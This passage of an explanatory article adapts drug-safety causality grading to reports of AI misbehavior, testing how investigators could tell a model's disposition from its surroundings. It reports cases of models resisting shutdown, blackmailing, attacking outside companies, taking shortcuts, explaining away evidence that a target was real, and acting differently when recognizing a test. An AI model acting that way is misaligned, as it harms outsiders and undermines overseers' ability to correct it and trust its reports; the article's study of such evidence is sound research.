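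In the Hugging Face case, negotiating access after the incident took until July 29. Assessors who already have access avoid that delay, and may also be able to ask for a copy of the model and its surroundings before the company shuts anything down. But the agreements leave the companies some control over what the public learns, and OpenAI's assessors could face the same problem as before if the agreed scope excludes training or the model itself.

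## Carrying the drug criteria over to AI reports

Two assessors with the same complete transcript could still disagree about whether the model's disposition or its surroundings produced the behavior. A grading scale like those used for adverse drug events might at least show where they disagree.

### Existing proposals

Most work connecting the two fields so far has used AI to assess drug reports. Lopez and colleagues had AI agents apply the Naranjo questions to these reports, and Ha and colleagues had language models apply the WHO-UMC categories. As of December 2026, no published work appears to use either method to assess whether a model's disposition caused a particular episode of misbehavior.

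The closest proposal is *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI systems in healthcare. It presents dechallenge, rechallenge and the six WHO-UMC categories alongside three steps for investigating an AI error: reproduce it, vary the parts of the system to find the one responsible, and retrain the system if necessary. The parts include scanners, the software that prepares the data and the people who interpret the results, so an investigation could trace the error to a faulty scanner or a faulty model. The paper does not propose causality grades for AI cases.

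*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) draws on Bradford Hill instead. It argues that statistical patterns in AI outputs could justify action, just as Hill and Doll could justify action against smoking without knowing how smoke causes cancer. This argument concerns general causation, so it can't explain what caused an individual episode.

Anthropic published grades for its 2026 incidents, as colors from green to red. Mythos 5 received red for how it treated evidence that its surroundings were real, while the internal research model received yellow and Opus 4.7 received green. But the colors show how worrying Anthropic finds each behavior, not how likely it is that a disposition caused it. Drug assessors rate severity and causality separately, because a drug may be an unlikely cause of a very serious event.

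### Each criterion as an AI test

The table gives the nearest AI test for each of the main drug criteria, with a case that illustrates it.

| Drug criterion | Test for an AI report | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Prior reports | Look for similar behavior in earlier tests and incidents | Anthropic had already seen reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview |
| Timing | Check that the model had seen the supposed reason before it acted | Opus 4.7 called its target a real website about 20 actions before it began downloading user data |
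| Dechallenge | Remove part of the context, or substitute another model | Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed less often after investigators deleted one instruction |
| Rechallenge | Resample from the same point without changes | The internal research model rarely repeated its decision to stop |
| Alternative causes | Clarify the instruction, repair the tool or correct the false belief | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown once its instructions gave shutdown priority |
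| Placebo | Make a similar edit with neutral content | A neutral opening to its reasoning had little effect on the internal research model |
| Dose | Increase or reduce the suspected cause | Kimi K2 Thinking took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix |
| Objective evidence | Confirm the action from records the model couldn't alter | METR's investigators used Hugging Face's own timeline for some details |

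Some of these tests are weaker than the drug versions. A rash that appears before the first dose counts against amoxicillin as the cause, but timing can't count against a disposition in the same way, because a disposition always exists before the action it supposedly caused. Timing can only rule out particular reasons for the action. For example, an agent that never learned what the folder held can't have deleted it to destroy incriminating logs.

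### Repeating a run without carry-over

Rerunning a model has one great advantage over rechallenge with a drug. The man whose depression returned on semaglutide had been off the drug for two weeks. Alanazi and Alanazi put its half-life at about one week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier exposure remained when he restarted:

(1/2)² = 1/4

Drug assessors treat a second episode after re-exposure as supporting evidence, not confirmation, because a doctor cannot return the patient to their condition before the first dose. A model restarted from a saved transcript retains nothing from the previous replay, so investigators can return it to the same moment hundreds of times.

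Carry-over can still occur within a transcript if a replay starts after the model has already misbehaved. Starting from the beginning avoids this, but the model may then never reach the situation investigators want to study.

Hundreds of replays can also contain less information than their number suggests. Anthropic notes that its repeated samples from the same action were highly correlated, so collecting more of them would barely have improved its precision. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

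n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per situation, and r is the correlation between runs from the same situation. Suppose that investigators run 10 situations 100 times each and that r is 0.5. Their 1,000 runs are then worth about

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20

independent ones for estimating how the model behaves across situations. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 20 situations would nearly double that.

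### When the suspect is inside the model

A doctor who stops amoxicillin removes the suspected cause of the reaction without changing the patient's infection. An investigator who edits a prompt changes the model's context but leaves the suspected cause, a disposition in the model, in place.

Let p(m, c) be the rate at which model m shows a behavior in context c. Resampling estimates that one rate. Context ablation compares two contexts:

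p(m, c) − p(m, c′)

Model substitution compares two models:

p(m, c) − p(m′, c)

Only the last comparison changes the disposition. Context ablation mostly identifies triggers and tests alternative causes, though it can provide indirect evidence for a disposition if investigators can use the disposition to predict which edits will matter. Because a disposition by definition extends across situations, investigators also need to estimate p(m, c) in contexts very different from the original.

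Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, describe a systematic way to vary the context. They measure how 12 features of a model's environment affect its unsanctioned behavior, using Bayesian generalized linear models. In a simple model of this kind, each feature adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the behavior:

log odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. A feature with a coefficient b of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2.

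UK AISI classifies six of the features as strategic, including a conflict between the AI and its operators, a threat to its continued operation, and monitoring of its actions. These should affect the behavior if the model is pursuing goals such as self-preservation. If only the other six affected it, that explanation would look weak. The method also includes safeguards against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. These safeguards partly address the worry that an investigator who tries enough edits will always find one that makes the behavior disappear.

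Substituting a different model has its own weakness, because the models usually differ in ability as well as disposition. Retraining the same model isolates disposition better, as Anthropic did when it gave a version of Mythos 5 extra practice at accepting failure.

The most direct method is to change a model's internal computation. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed a pattern in models' activations that seemed to produce refusals. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities stayed nearly the same. Anthropic read Mythos 5's activations but reports no experiment that altered them.

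### Neutral edits and simulated settings

Any edit might change a model's behavior just by interrupting it, so investigators need a placebo. For the internal research model, Anthropic's neutral opening served as one. The formula for the nocebo ratio, applied to how often the model backed off with that opening (14%), with no edit (5.5%) and with a statement that the target was real (100%), gives

(14 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5) ≈ 9%

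About 9% of the statement's effect also occurred with neutral text, whereas about 90% of the symptoms on statins also occurred with a placebo. The statement's content therefore accounted for nearly all of its effect.

Some edits can serve as rough placebos for others. In the Opus 4.7 transcript, the business record and the banner forbidding access both added official-looking text, but only the banner made much difference. For the shutdown experiments, a suitable placebo would be an irrelevant sentence as long and as forceful as the clarified instruction.

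A placebo can't correct for a simulated setting, because both versions of the transcript take place in the simulation. Patients in the statin trial couldn't tell which tablets contained the drug, but models often suspect that they are in a simulation, which can make them behave better or worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognized which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it.

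More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. Anthropic says the human messages in its own simulations can reveal that the conversation isn't real, because a language model wrote them.

### Three levels of evidence

Much of the disagreement about these cases arises because people draw a conclusion of one kind from evidence of another. Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence:

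- Behavioral evidence establishes what a model does. It supports a claim such as "in this setting, with this method of scoring, the model resists shutdown in 7% of runs."
- Functional evidence establishes what the behavior leads to, such as whether a model's false statements actually mislead people across a range of realistic situations.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behavior happens. It requires experiments that change the suspected cause and test other explanations.

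Researchers can establish the levels out of order, since they can show why a model does something without first showing that it harms anyone. The cause could be something other than a disposition, such as a training signal, a prompt, the software around the model or something inside it. In the blackmail experiment, for example, deleting a sentence provided causal evidence that identified part of the prompt as a cause.

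Gupta and colleagues also ran several checks on existing methods. The first two concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The team rescored one set of model outputs with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so two studies could report rates that differ more than threefold even if their models behaved identically.

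Their second check was in effect a placebo for retraining. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two harmless datasets. One expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other gave correct answers to ordinary questions with a scatological theme. After training on the first, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned, and after training on the second, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) did. An earlier study that trained models on deliberately misaligned code had found 4.01%. Harmful training data may add less than it seems to, but the comparison is loose because the figures come from different experiments and the choice of judge alone can change a rate by more than the gap between them.

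The third check tested two probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes labeled 87% to 100% of responses deceptive when the model said false things without trying to fool anyone, for example when it was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. They did better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive text, with error rates below 36%. These probes seem to respond to falsehood or role-play rather than to an intention to deceive, though other probes may do better.

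Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed. In one, the model is asked to present the tax authorities with a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge is told that the donation never happened, but the model isn't, so an honest model could fail. The benchmark's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, but as with drug assessments, high agreement didn't guarantee that the answers were right.

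Demands for more evidence can delay action, as they did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer this objection by saying that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. They ask only that people not describe an uncertain cause as settled. This is close to Hill's view that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong.

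Under the drug criteria, a claim such as "the model recognized it was being evaluated" would also be a hypothesis that needs independent evidence. Anthropic, however, says it most trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a weak reason, given that its July account went wrong by relying on what the models said. When Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Replays also have problems, but they measure what a model does.

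### Grading a disposition

Researchers have adapted the WHO-UMC categories to treatments other than drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applies them to a procedure that leaves threads in the body, and judges local reactions mainly by whether they occurred at the treatment site. The categories below adapt the WHO-UMC ones to assess the claim that a model's disposition was a cause of a reported behavior. They were written for this reference as an illustration, and nobody has tested them.

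| Category | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Certain | Everything required for "probable"; changing the disposition, by retraining or internal intervention, largely removes the behavior in the original situation, and a placebo change does not |
| Probable | The model behaves similarly in clearly different settings; comparable models usually don't; instructions, faults and honest mistakes are unlikely to explain the behavior by themselves |
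| Possible | The behavior fits the disposition, but something else could also explain it, or nobody has run the tests that would tell |
| Unlikely | Another explanation accounts for the behavior, and the disposition's own predictions fail |
| Conditional | Investigators expect important evidence that they don't yet have |
| Unassessable | The evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can recover it |

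An assessor has to name the disposition before grading it, because the same episode can be evidence for one disposition and against another. The shutdown experiments therefore need two grades, one for each disposition.

| Case | Suspected disposition | Grade | Would raise the grade | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | To preserve itself | Unlikely | Models resist even when they have no task to finish | Models accept a threat of deletion that they clearly believe |
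| Shutdown | To finish a task despite a request to stop | Possible | Models comply once they learn that another model will finish the task | An irrelevant sentence restores compliance just as well |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | To avoid tedious work | Possible | It takes shortcuts in other tedious tasks | It readily fixes hundreds of trivial errors |
| Mythos 5 | To press on with a task and explain away signs of harm | Probable | The retrained version stops attacking in the rebuilt exercise | Other models attack as often when they can't recognize a test |
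| Opus 4.7 | To assume permission without checking | Possible | It makes the same assumption in other kinds of work | It usually checks in other kinds of work |
| Hugging Face | To attack outsiders in order to fool a scorer | Possible | Agents attack even when they work alone | Agents that work alone never attack |

For shutdown, self-preservation is an "unlikely" cause because Gemini complied both under a threat of deletion and when shutdown came after the task. A tendency to finish tasks fits those results better, but so do unclear instructions. Grok 4 should be assessed separately because it kept resisting after the instructions became fairly clear. If it also resisted in a quite different task, a tendency to finish tasks could be rated a "probable" cause of its resistance.

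Kimi gets a low grade even though *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that its laziness was real. The evidence comes from only one coding environment, which isn't enough to establish a disposition.

Mythos 5 is the strongest case. It attacked outsiders in two real incidents, and in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise it did something severely harmful more than twice as often as any of the other seven Claude models. It maintained its false belief that everything was simulated by explaining away evidence. Explaining away evidence is part of the suspected disposition, so the false belief isn't a separate explanation.

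The grade isn't "certain" because Anthropic tested the retrained version for biased reasoning but not for attacks. The origin of the disposition is also unclear. It may come from a habit, seen in some practice tasks, of excusing reckless acts because a website was simulated. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in about 0.14% of runs on those tasks. Opus 5 did it in about 0.21% but was far less likely to attack, so the habit alone can't explain the difference.

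Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, but all four used the same exercise. When Anthropic put other models into Opus 4.7's transcript, most held back only about 20% to 41% of the time, not much more often than Opus 4.7's 17%. Either these models share the tendency or the exercise misled them all. Given how much the banner reduced Opus 4.7's attacks, it is "unlikely" that the model was willing to attack a company it knew was off limits, which is the more serious charge.

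In the Hugging Face case, the agents knew they were acting outside their task, which counts against an honest mistake. But they also influenced one another. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing their tests, sometimes under pressure from others acting as recruiters. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A wish to pass can't explain running such experiments, so group pressure or a trained habit of cooperation probably contributed.

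"Conditional" would fit this case better if OpenAI had agreed to let someone run the encrypted model. Meanwhile, researchers could learn something from GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and is publicly available.

Other assessors might well choose different grades, so a fair trial of the categories would measure how often assessors agree. It could also check whether their grades are correct, which is rarely possible with drugs. Researchers could train a model to have a known disposition, mix its transcripts with those of ordinary models in faulty environments, and ask assessors to grade them without knowing which is which. The results might overstate how accurate assessors are on real reports, because a deliberately trained disposition may be easier to spot than one that arose by accident.

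### What a total score would add

It would be easy to turn the AI tests into a questionnaire and add up the points as Naranjo's group did, but the total could point the wrong way. Take the invented agent that deleted the audit logs. Suppose it deletes the folder in every replay and stops as soon as investigators repair the disk tool. With Naranjo's points, it would get two for timing, one because the behavior stopped, two because it recurred and one for objective evidence, and lose one because the faulty tool could explain it:

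2 + 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5

The rating would be "probable," although the repair is strong evidence that the tool misled the agent. In a drug case, the dechallenge point counts toward the suspected drug because the doctor withdrew that drug. Here the point would still count toward the suspected cause, even though the investigator removed a rival cause instead.

As with drugs, the total would also depend heavily on the question about alternative causes. That question alone decided between "possible" and "probable" in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*. AI reports nearly always involve some unclear instruction or artificial setting. A strict assessor would subtract a point almost every time, and a lenient one would often add two, so the totals might depend more on the assessor than on the model.

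The questions would still be useful without the total, as they are for drugs. If Anthropic had published a list of answers with its July account, the entries for edited transcripts, other models and placebo edits would have been blank, and readers could have seen how much the conclusion depended on the models' own words.

A rough total might also help a company decide which episodes to investigate first, since monitoring can flag far more than people can study. In Japanese hospitals, even a version of the Naranjo scale with four equally weighted questions ranked real reactions above false alarms fairly well. An AI version might do the same if it gave points only for results that favor a disposition over other explanations, such as recurrence in a different setting or a clear difference from other models.
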